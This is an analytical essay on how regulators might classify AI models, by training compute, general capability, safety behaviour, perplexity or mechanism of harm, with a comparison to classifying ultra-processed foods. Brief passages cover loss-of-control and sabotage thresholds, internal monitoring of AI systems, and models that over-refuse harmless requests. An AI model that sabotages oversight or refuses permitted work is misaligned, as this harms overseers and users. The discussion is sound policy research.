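The class would also become more mixed. When Grok-3 came out, having taken about 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train, the American definition would have covered one model at the leading edge. According to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would take about 10^28 operations by early 2027, a hundred times the threshold. The definition would by then cover models ranging from the largest down to those trained with a hundredth as much compute.

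The latest published count is too old to test the projection for 2027. Epoch AI's list of models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP ends in mid-2025 and includes 33 models. Only two have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose estimate Epoch AI calls speculative. Eight others have no estimate, so some of them could also be above 10^26.

The number also depends on what counts as a model. Epoch AI counts each large training run once, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built from it are one entry. A law that treated every released version as a separate model would cover more models. Epoch AI also leaves out models that companies have not made public.

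Outsiders often cannot tell which side of a threshold a model is on. Epoch AI rates only 9 of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and lists another 22 models that are probably below 10^25 operations but might not be. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often estimates compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which put the model on the wrong side of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Such estimates are also poor evidence that compute and ability rise together, because the method is based on that assumption.

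### Equal abilities on both sides of a threshold

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale of capability. They then related capability to compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the amount that capability rises with compute, and b the quality of the training methods. They estimated k as 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

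e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Suppose a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations to reach some dangerous ability. A year later, a developer could reach it with 3.3 × 10^25, and a year after that with 5.6 × 10^24. All three models would be equally dangerous in this respect, but the first would be above both the American and the EU threshold, the second only above the EU's, and the third above neither. This example assumes that the number of operations needed falls 6-fold each year, but that rate is very uncertain. Depending on the model family and the statistical error, the estimates ranged from no improvement to a 50-fold fall each year.

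Legislators who want to cover every model above a certain level of danger would need to keep lowering the training-compute threshold as algorithms improve. Legislators who want to cover only the leading models would need to keep raising it as the largest training runs grow. A fixed threshold will gradually fail at both aims, because it will miss more of the capable models below it and include more models that are far behind the leaders.

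Distillation can have the same effect without any delay. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" model to imitate text the teacher writes. Suppose the teacher has a trillion parameters and learns from 50 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training takes 3 × 10^26 operations. A student with 30 billion parameters that learns from 10 trillion tokens takes only 1.8 × 10^24. If the student learns the teacher's skill at, say, finding software flaws, the two models share that skill but are on opposite sides of both thresholds.

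The student's total compute depends on what the law counts. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so if the teacher wrote all 10 trillion tokens, that took another 2 × 10^25 operations. Including these puts the student above the EU's threshold but not the American one, and adding the teacher's own training puts it above both. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the teacher's compute can distort the relationship between compute and capability.

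A developer or user can also spend compute when the model answers. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Suppose a small model can break into a certain computer system in 10 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 percent

With repeated attempts, a model can do as well as a much larger one that succeeds 88 percent of the time on its first try, although its training compute hasn't changed. Repeated attempts work for break-ins because the attacker can see which one succeeded. They would help much less with designing a pathogen, where someone might need weeks in a laboratory to find out which of 20 designs worked. Compute used at answering time may therefore weaken the link between training compute and danger more in hacking than in biology.

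Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that existing compute thresholds do not count the operations a model performs while answering. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative. Developers of the largest models can also use these methods, so a model with far more training compute than its rivals may still be ahead of them.

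### Compute as a first filter

Bommasani and colleagues concluded that training compute "should not be used alone". Besides the problems with algorithms, distillation and answering time, they point out that different types of model need very different amounts of it. Epoch AI found that some image generators near the top of the rankings probably took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, and it found no publicly known biology model above that number. Training compute is also a poor guide to risk because it doesn't reflect how a developer releases a model or how many people use it.

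Bommasani and colleagues think that compute, if legislators use it at all, may work best as an initial filter that cheaply picks out developers for closer scrutiny. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, 10 of which are dangerous, and a thorough assessment costs a million dollars per model. If 30 models are above the compute threshold, including 8 of the dangerous ones, assessing only those 30 saves 70 million dollars and finds 8 of the 10 dangerous models. The main drawback is that nobody assesses the other two.

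A filter therefore needs another way to include models below its threshold. In the EU, the Commission can add models on other grounds, such as having at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to models that the threshold misses. California uses compute as the definition itself, so its threshold is more than a filter. Bommasani and colleagues had also advised against general tests of company size, such as California's revenue test, because fairly small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential models.

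Critics and defenders of compute thresholds may disagree less than they seem to. Ansari cites the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to base regulation on, and others who defend thresholds as a practical tool. Ansari considers thresholds necessary but not sufficient. When Bommasani and colleagues invited comments on a draft, some people called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted the draft to reject them more firmly, but everyone who discussed thresholds accepted that they had significant flaws.

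The flaws do not show that another single measure would be better. Hazard tests measure something closer to what legislators care about, but Bommasani and colleagues consider it an open question which tests are trustworthy enough to use in law. Using a filter that is easy to apply, followed by hazard tests, seems better than using either alone, provided that regulators keep looking for dangerous models below the threshold.

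### Whether abilities rise together

A compute threshold would sort models better if a model that was good at one thing was usually good at everything else. Researchers can check this with principal component analysis. Suppose they give many models two tests and plot each model as a dot, with one score on each axis. If the models that do well on one test also do well on the other, the dots lie close to a sloping line. A model's position along the line then describes it almost as well as its two scores.

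Principal component analysis finds the line that captures as much of the variation as possible, and works equally well with ten or twelve tests. Researchers usually put all the tests on the same scale first. The line is called the first component, and the result to look for is its share of the total variance. If there are n tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the share is:

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

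The first component accounts for 8 percent of the variance in twelve tests if they are unrelated (r = 0) and 100 percent if they are perfectly correlated (r = 1).

Zhu (2026, *One Capability or Many?*) analysed the scores of 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, coding and professional work from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4 percent of the variance in scores. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*) got a similar result for 156 models and ten benchmarks. They used factor analysis, a related method that looks for hidden traits behind the scores, and one factor explained 75 percent of the variance. Their data also came from Artificial Analysis, so the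 two results are not fully independent.

These shares are high, but models with the same general score can still differ in ways that matter. If a general score explains 79.4 percent of the variance on a typical benchmark, the unexplained 20.6 percent has a standard deviation √0.206 ≈ 0.45 times that of the benchmark scores. Two models with the same general score would typically differ by √2 × 0.45 ≈ 0.64 standard deviations on that benchmark. If its scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that is a gap of about 10 points. Some of the gap will be measurement error, but some could be a real difference in skill.

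Ho and colleagues found such differences when they compared models' actual scores with the scores their single scale predicted. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that included images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Zhu also found that several factors predicted scores on the professional benchmarks somewhat better than one general score did, explaining 81 percent of the variance instead of 77. This advantage appeared only with the linear methods, which fitted the data best.

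### Samples and benchmarks

One study suggests that abilities are coming apart. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, sorted models by release date and analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and coding:

| Period | Models | Share of variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
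| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared in the last period. They may have improved more at hard mathematics than at recalling facts, which would weaken the correlation between the two. But the last figure comes from only four models. Scores from four models can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Krakauer treats the result as provisional. Zhu's sample from July 2026 is much larger and more recent, and its first component still accounted for 79.4 percent of the variance.

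When Krakauer analysed the models from all periods together, the first component always explained at least 90 percent of the variance. New AI models are better than old ones at almost everything, so abilities look closely linked in a sample that includes both. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, taller ones read much better because they are older, but among ten-year-olds height is only weakly related to reading ability.

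A regulator needs the correlation across all models to separate this year's leading models from those of three years ago, but needs the correlation among models of about the same age to decide whether the leading models are similar enough to share the same duties.

Zhu tried to separate these effects by removing the part of each score that release date could predict. The main factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks then fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though with only 96 configurations, the fall could be due to chance. Krakauer also removed the trend over time from a set of five benchmarks and 19 models, and the variance explained by the first component fell from 90 to 77 percent. Abilities therefore still seem to rise together among models of similar age, though probably less closely.

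Large samples can also mislead. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 entries on another leaderboard, many of them altered or merged versions of a few original models. If 50 entries are variants of one model, their similar scores are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50. After accounting for this, the study found a general ability plus a separate skill for each benchmark. Model size, one of the two factors that determine training compute, was very consistently related to general ability, which supports using compute as a rough filter. But as models grew, better results on one benchmark sometimes came with worse results on another.

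The choice of benchmarks matters just as much. A study that includes five mathematics tests will probably find that one ability explains most of the scores. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models tests adapted from human psychology. The models' average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, but their score on a visual puzzle test alone correlated at only 0.09. Zhu notes that earlier researchers found as many as eight separate abilities, partly because they used different rules for deciding how many to keep.

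None of these studies measured whether a model can help make a weapon, so strong general ability does not prove that the hazards rise together. OpenAI's tests showed a large improvement in hacking from Sol to Astra but little change on most of the biology tests. Developers may also be able to remove the cause of a correlation. If models are good at both chemistry and coding because their developers train them on nearly everything available, a developer that left out dangerous chemistry could produce a model that codes very well but knows little about poisons.

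### Safety behaviour has several dimensions

Risk depends on what a model will do as well as on what it can do. Two models may both be able to explain how to make a poison, while only one will do so for a stranger. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for common traits in this kind of behaviour. They gave language models eight safety benchmarks with more than 5,000 questions in total. For each benchmark, they estimated how safely each model behaved, adjusting for each question's difficulty and how well it distinguished between models. They then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete results.

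One factor explained 47 percent of the variance, two explained 69 percent and three explained 77 percent. The 47 percent is best compared with the 75 percent that Haznitrama and colleagues found for ability, also by factor analysis. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues settled on three traits:

- Refusal strictness is how readily a model turns down requests that seem harmful.
- Truthfulness includes avoiding common false beliefs. It was almost unrelated to strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.
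- Contextual harm partly concerns health questions where the danger depends on the situation. It had a correlation of 0.65 with strictness.

Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones that merely looked suspicious, so scores on the two kinds of benchmark were negatively correlated, at around −0.7. A single safety score would hide this trade-off. For example, a model that refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and answers 60 percent of the harmless ones would average 77.5 percent, the same as a model that refuses 75 percent and answers 80 percent, but the second model would help with five times as many harmful requests.

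The number of traits is less certain. One version of the statistical test for the number of factors supported three, and another supported two. The two benchmarks behind contextual harm were also the only ones the researchers scored by matching set phrases, so the scoring method may explain part of what they have in common. A single trait still seems unlikely, because one factor fitted the data badly.

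A single score may therefore capture most of the variation in models' capability but not in their safety behaviour. Training compute could still be a reasonable basis for deciding which developers must test their models thoroughly, since more capable models can usually do more harm. It is a worse basis for deciding which safeguards the models need, because two models trained with the same amount of compute may need different ones. A model that answers too many dangerous questions needs stricter training or filters, while one that confidently states falsehoods needs a different remedy.

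### Perplexity as a single yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another way to put models on one scale. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text it has not seen before. The model gives a probability to every possible token, and researchers look at the probability p that it gave to the one that actually came next. They average over the whole text:

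loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model with lower perplexity predicts tokens better. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports some of OpenAI's published figures. OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code (a perplexity of 2.7). By the time the loss had fallen to about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1), models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. Under the chief scientist's proposal, developers would agree on a first limit and would not cross it until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specified milestone.

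Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it measures the result of training instead of the amount of computation used. If a developer finds an algorithm that trains an equally capable model with a sixth of the operations, the training compute falls but the perplexity stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone for this reason. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one measure among several.

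Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures but pointed out that nobody can compare them with OpenAI's, because each company tests on its own code, and one company's code may be more repetitive and easier to predict. Testing all the companies' models on the same secret text, kept by an independent body, could solve this problem. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so the body would have to calculate the loss per character.

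Kaplan's other objection would apply even if developers all measured perplexity on the same text. They measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it misses later improvements. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and may let it reason for longer. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan gave the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. Both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index and o1 scored 142.5. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1 at its high setting was 0.51 units above GPT-4o, almost as much as leading models gained in a year.

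Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". This is a forecast about how companies would respond. The example of o1 shows that a developer could stay within a limit on perplexity and still make its model much more capable, but it does not show that reinforcement learning is more dangerous.

OpenAI's proposal leaves each company to measure its own models, while Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators could check the perplexity scores and test the finished models. Testing the finished models is more important for assessing safety behaviour, because developers teach a model what to refuse mostly after pretraining. Two models could have the same perplexity even if one refused every request for help with a cyberattack and the other refused none.

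## Classification by mechanism: the proposals and how they have fared

Compute, general capability and perplexity measure how powerful a model is, but not how it might cause harm. Sorting models by the mechanism of harm would show this and also suggest a remedy. Researchers have proposed such schemes for both foods and AI. A few are now part of laws or company policies, but only some of the food schemes have any experimental support.

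### Foods sorted by what makes people overeat

Many of these food schemes start from three properties that could make people eat too much: energy density, eating rate and hyper-palatability. Under a definition by the psychologist Tera Fazzino and colleagues, a food is hyper-palatable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- More than 25 percent of its calories come from fat, and sodium makes up at least 0.3 percent of its weight.
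- More than 20 percent of its calories come from fat and more than 20 percent from sugar.
- More than 40 percent of its calories come from starchy carbohydrates, and sodium makes up at least 0.2 percent of its weight.

These properties cut across NOVA's groups, as typical values for four foods show:

| Food | NOVA group | Calories per gram | Hyper-palatable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cola | 4 | 0.4 | No |
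| Packaged wholemeal bread with an emulsifier | 4 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Cheddar cheese | 3 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Flavoured crisps | 4 | 5.2 | Yes |

Cola scores best on both measures, although cohort studies link sweetened drinks with more diabetes and mostly find no such link for bread. Accounting for eating rate partly corrects this. Eating 25 grams of bread a minute supplies 60 calories a minute, while drinking 300 grams of cola a minute supplies about 120. A scheme based on only one or two mechanisms can therefore rank foods worse than NOVA does.

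There is fairly good evidence that these properties affect how much people eat. Texture alone may account for most of the difference in intake between Forde and colleagues' two ultra-processed diets. Fazzino, Hall and others analysed meals from two hospital trials with four diets, only one of which was ultra-processed. On all four, people ate more calories at meals that were more energy-dense, were eaten faster or contained more hyper-palatable food. NOVA cannot explain differences between meals from the same NOVA group. But these trials lasted weeks, and no long-term study appears to have shown that a classification built on these properties predicts diabetes or heart disease better than NOVA.

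Some food scientists want to require causal evidence for any classification. *Guiding Principles for Science-Based Food Classification Systems Focused on Processing and Formulation* (2025) recommends separating foods only by properties with a known biological link to health, and treating other associations as preliminary. It points out that an extruder can make either fibre-rich cereal or puffed snacks, so little can be inferred about a product from the process alone. The institute behind the project convened scientists from government, universities and industry. They produced nine principles but no classification, so there is no scheme to test yet.

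A task force of the International Union of Food Science and Technology went further and proposed two scores, one for a food's formulation (the choice of ingredients and their amounts) and one for its processing (the treatment they then receive). The task force thinks NOVA confuses the two, according to FoodNavigator-Asia's *Experts call for clearer NOVA classification guidelines*. Each score could measure how much that step changes the food's Nutrient Rich Food Index. The best-known version of this index adds up how much 100 calories of the food contribute to the daily requirements for nine desirable nutrients, then subtracts their contribution to the daily limits for saturated fat, added sugar and sodium.

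Suppose that plain oats have a nutrient index of 60. Adding sugar and salt lowers it to 35, and baking destroys some vitamins and lowers it to 30. The cereal's formulation score is −25 and its processing score is −5, so the manufacturer should change the recipe before the baking process. NOVA would put the cereal in one group without separating the two effects. However, the index ignores texture, so a soft cereal and a crunchy one with the same nutrients would score the same even if people ate far more of the soft one. The task force hopes to add measures of how filling a food is. Nobody appears to have tested whether the formulation and processing scores predict disease.

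### Food laws and reformulation

In October 2025 California became the first US state to define ultra-processed food in law. The law, AB 1264, covers school food and starts with a broad class similar to NOVA's fourth group. A food is in this class if it contains an additive such as an emulsifier, colour or flavouring, and either is high in saturated fat, sodium or added sugar or contains a substance such as an artificial sweetener.

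The state's health department then has until June 2028 to define a narrower class, "ultraprocessed foods of concern". Among other things, it must consider whether other governments restrict an ingredient and whether research links the food or its ingredients to harms such as cancer, obesity or diabetes. Schools must start phasing out these foods by July 2029 and stop serving them by July 2035.

This design could meet the critics' main objection, because a packaged wholemeal loaf could be in the broad class and still stay on the school menu. Whether it works will depend on rules the department has yet to write.

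Moran, Khandpur and Roberto (2026), in *Identifying ultra-processed foods for policy*, warn against identifying ultra-processed foods by their additives at all. They argue that manufacturers will switch to new additives that do the same job. When the United States banned the colouring Red No. 2 in 1976, companies turned to Red No. 3, and regulators took almost 50 years to ban that one over the same concerns. After several countries banned bisphenol A from babies' bottles, companies replaced it with bisphenols S and F, which have similar structures and effects on hormones.

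Regulating additives by function instead of by name would make substitution harder, but Moran and colleagues see problems with that too. Xanthan gum can preserve one product and thicken another. Under NOVA, only its use as a thickener makes a food ultra-processed, and manufacturers don't have to disclose which use they intended.

Their remedy is to define what is *not* ultra-processed, one kind of food at a time. Yogurt would qualify if it contained only milk, live cultures and ingredients from a short list that includes fruit, honey, sugar and vitamins. Yogurt with any other ingredient, such as modified starch, would automatically be ultra-processed. A new additive would therefore put a food into the regulated class by default, and a manufacturer seeking an exception for a preservative would have to prove that the preservative made the food safer. A government could still exempt a whole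 kind of food in some settings, such as bread and yogurt in schools.

A definition like this is hard to evade, but it sorts foods by mechanism even less than California's law does. It would pass a yogurt with a lot of cane sugar and fail an unsweetened one with a little modified starch. Moran and colleagues accept this and would leave sugar to separate rules.

Reformulating a product is less likely to defeat a rule that targets a cause of harm, because a manufacturer that lowers a food's energy density to avoid a tax also removes some of the reason for the tax. The rule must still cover the causes that matter. According to Moran and colleagues, American schools responded to nutrient standards by serving pizza with an enriched crust and reduced-fat pepperoni, which met the standards but was still junk food.

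AI developers can reformulate too, for example by distilling a large model into a small one that falls below a compute threshold. A default like the one for yogurt could also work for AI. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how American chemicals law treats any substance missing from an official inventory as new and requires permission to manufacture it. A law could similarly treat a model as "frontier" until regulators understood its abilities and risks. Developers could not escape the law by finding an unlisted method, but somebody would have to decide, without a simple test, when regulators understood a model well enough.

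### A separate threshold for each hazard

Leading AI companies already sort their own models by mechanism. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and defines a "critical capability level" for each, which is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. It then tests models for early signs that they are approaching a level. The current version, 3.1, adds lower "tracked" levels for some hazards, where the harm would be significant but not severe.

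The EU has a similar list in its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, which helps developers meet the duties that come with the systemic-risk tier. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains that the code concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The table compares these with the hazards for which the companies have set thresholds.

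| Hazard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Two thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | No | Yes, exploratory | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Two thresholds | Not one of the four |
| Loss of control or sabotage by the model | Yes | Under study | A tracked level | Yes |

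Only weapons have a full threshold in all four columns. The companies and the EU started from much the same question, how a powerful model could cause a catastrophe, but drew up different lists. Sorting by mechanism therefore still requires deciding which hazards count.

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a hazard only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the framework and put other hazards, such as models that undermine safeguards, in a group for further research. Requiring a hazard to be measurable makes the thresholds easier to apply, but it can exclude a serious hazard that nobody has a good test for.

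Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how safeguards can follow from the mechanism. It has four thresholds:

- A model could help novices with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include filters on questions and answers, exemptions for trusted users, and security against theft of the model.
- A model could replace experts in developing new ones. Anthropic would apply similar protections to more uses, and advise governments on detecting the likeliest threats.
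- People rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and some ability to act covertly, so sabotage is plausible. Safeguards here may include monitoring the systems' behaviour inside the company, reviewing their code and limiting their access.
- AI could replace the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical development work, and wants much stronger security across the industry.

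Whether a model crosses the sabotage threshold depends on how it is used as well as what it can do. A model that is below the threshold as a homework helper could cross it once a company lets it help train its successor.

To illustrate the research threshold, suppose that developers normally use three times as much compute each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together equal a 9-fold increase in compute. At double that pace, one year would bring two years' progress, equal to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

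These definitions have not been stable. The policy's list of versions shows five between February and July 2026, and Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still lists the July version as the latest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists changes to the thresholds for AI research and for new weapons. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and instead asks developers to make a strong case that their models are safe. It also notes that two companies may have very different ideas of a strong case.

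OpenAI's Astra is the best example of a threshold for one hazard changing what a company does. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the company's first at that level, and announced that the rating required stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. But OpenAI was rewriting its framework at the same time, so the rules attached to the threshold were changing as Astra approached it.

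Hazards with separate thresholds can still get the same safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends level 2+ security against theft for models that reach its critical thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, though for different reasons. Weapons are hard to defend against, but the people a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. Defenders can use AI against cyberattacks, and manipulation tends to do its damage more slowly. The company recommends higher levels, 3 and 4, only for its two AI research thresholds. For preventing theft, a single "misuse" tier would therefore work as well as three separate ones. The separation matters more for filters and monitoring, which the company adapts to each hazard.

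How a model is treated can also depend on what competitors have released. If another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own model adds little risk. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework, welcomes the new tracked levels but notes that the company still relies on its own judgement and has limited outside accountability.

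The EU code depends less on one company's judgement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that signing is voluntary, but developers that comply are presumed to meet the AI Act. Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test their models if they can find any. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. The code keeps the EU's broad tier rather than replacing it with smaller ones. A compute threshold still largely determines which models are in the tier, and the code breaks down the risks that their developers should assess.

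### Scenarios, influence and sectors

The most detailed proposal for AI uses is to classify them by scenario. Novelli and colleagues would assess each realistic use on four factors taken from climate change research: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and existing protections. They would choose a tier only after this assessment, so the same program could be high-risk in one place and minimal-risk in another.

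They then check whether the duties are proportionate, using a formula by the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. If the two values at stake are equally important and the evidence for each is equally good, it reduces to:

weight = seriousness of the harm the duty prevents / seriousness of the burden it imposes

Alexy scores a light interference as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4. Suppose high-risk duties are a moderate burden for the maker of an exam-scoring system. If a school never re-marks papers, a wrong grade is a serious harm, so the weight (harm divided by burden) is 4 / 2 = 2 and the duties are justified. If the school re-marks any paper on request, the harm may be light, so the weight is 1 / 2 = 0.5 and the duties are excessive.

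The formula makes the assessor's reasoning visible, but the result depends on whether the assessor calls a wrong grade "serious" or "moderate". There is no reason to expect assessors to agree on that more often than they agree on the tiers. The provider would also need to know the re-marking policy of every school that buys its program.

The EU has adopted little of this. Novelli and colleagues hoped that companies could use their method to show that a listed system posed no significant risk, as a 2023 draft of the Act would have allowed. The final Act replaced that option with the fixed conditions of Article 6(3). Providers could still use scenarios for the risk management that Article 9 requires, but this would not change which duties they have.

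Nannini (2025), in *From Categorical to Contextual*, makes a related proposal for recommender systems, which choose what to show each user. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the Act equates processing people's data with influencing them. Nannini warns that this could push companies from transparent personalisation towards opaque systems that avoid profiling. Nannini instead proposes a test based on how much weight the output has in a decision, whether people can reverse the outcome, how transparent the system is, and how much control users have.

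Suppose one job site lists every vacancy and uses a person's profile to suggest a few at the top, with an explanation and an off switch. Another shows each vacancy only to the people its software selects. Both profile their users, so both would be high-risk if they fall under Annex III. Nannini's test would separate them, because a person who never sees a vacancy cannot apply for it or object. The test follows the mechanism more closely than the profiling rule does, but the EU would probably have to amend the Act to adopt it. Nannini offers it as a way to interpret Article 6(3), but the Commission's draft guidelines reject any separate test of significant risk, and the profiling rule has no exception.

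Sector-by-sector rules have done somewhat better. Hacker, Kilian and Costas held 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups for *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (2025). Most participants supported the Act's aims, but companies struggled with classification and overlapping rules, and several participants doubted that fixed categories could work when so much harm depends on context. Hacker and colleagues recommend moving AI requirements for more products into each sector's own safety law, and eventually writing a separate EU law for AI in employment. The July 2026 amendment moved the AI requirements for machinery into that sector's safety law.

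Civil society groups in the study warned that "simplification" must not weaken people's rights. A practical objection is that a sector is only a rough guide to mechanism. A factory may use one AI system to choose its workers and another to stop a robot arm from hitting them. Those two systems belong to the same sector but need quite different safeguards. A hiring tool and a credit scorer, meanwhile, need similar tests for bias but would fall under different laws.

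### Six systems sorted again

The table sorts six familiar systems by four mechanisms: repeated wrongful decisions, physical failure, help to attackers, and loss of human control. The last column lists the main changes that might follow if duties depended on the mechanism.

| System | Present tier | Main mechanism | Duties that would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam scorer | High-risk | Repeated wrongful decisions | More emphasis on error rates for each group of students and a right to a re-mark |
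| Credit scorer | High-risk | Repeated wrongful decisions | More emphasis on bias tests, explanations and correction of data |
| Hiring tool | High-risk | Repeated wrongful decisions | The same, plus checks on a sample of rejected applicants |
| Water-supply controller | High-risk if the supplier is a "critical entity" | Physical failure | No bias tests; more on backup controls, alarms and safe shutdown |
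| Frontier chatbot | Frontier and systemic-risk model | Help to attackers; loss of human control | Filters and security for the first; internal monitoring and limited access for the second |
| Small biology model | None | Help to attackers | New duties to test for hazards before release and, if necessary, restrict access |

The three systems that assess people stay in the same group, which is a point in favour of Annex III. Their duties would mostly change in emphasis. The hiring tool needs an extra check because rejected applicants seldom learn of its mistakes.

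The water-supply controller would leave that group. Its provider would have fewer irrelevant duties, but the remaining ones might be stricter. Those duties would no longer depend on whether the member state had designated the supplier as a critical entity.

The biology model would change most, because it is in no tier today. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, might have covered it. *Legal Considerations* describes the order's reporting thresholds, which were 10^26 operations for general models but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. ESM3, at about 10^24, would have been above the lower threshold. Even that threshold would have missed a dangerous tool trained with fewer than 10^23 operations, and would have covered harmless ones trained with more.

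One system can belong to several groups. If an employer used the chatbot to rank applicants, it would also be part of a system that makes repeated wrongful decisions. Duties tied to mechanisms can simply add up in such cases, though companies would have more paperwork. The mechanism also doesn't determine how strict a duty should be. A hiring tool that handles 200 applications a year and one that handles 200,000 can go wrong in the same way, and a regulator would still have to decide whether both need the full set of checks.

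No published study appears to show that sorting AI systems by mechanism predicts harm better than the present tiers do. The incident records are too poor to test this, and nobody has measured how often different people would assign the same system to the same mechanism. The nearest evidence is that Astra was much better than its predecessor at hacking but not much better at most biology tasks. Separate ratings for hacking and biology therefore contain information that a single label loses, but nobody yet knows whether models with worse ratings go on to cause more harm.

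The current case for sorting by mechanism is that it helps people choose safeguards, not that it predicts harm. That case is fairly strong when the mechanisms differ as much as those behind a biased loan decision and a burst pipe.

### The tests a new definition must pass

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants to replace fixed compute thresholds with a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to write the definition with industry and update it regularly. This would keep the class small even as more models pass 10^26 operations.

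Maldonado would also keep the frontier class separate from civil-rights law. Frontier laws address mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, which depend on what a model can do. Discrimination and surveillance depend on how people use a system, so laws like Colorado's regulate that use. This approach sorts hazards into separate laws by mechanism, and it fits the six systems quite well. The chatbot would fall under the frontier law, and the three systems that judge people would fall under the others. The small biology model would still be hard to place, because Maldonado describes frontier models as general-purpose.

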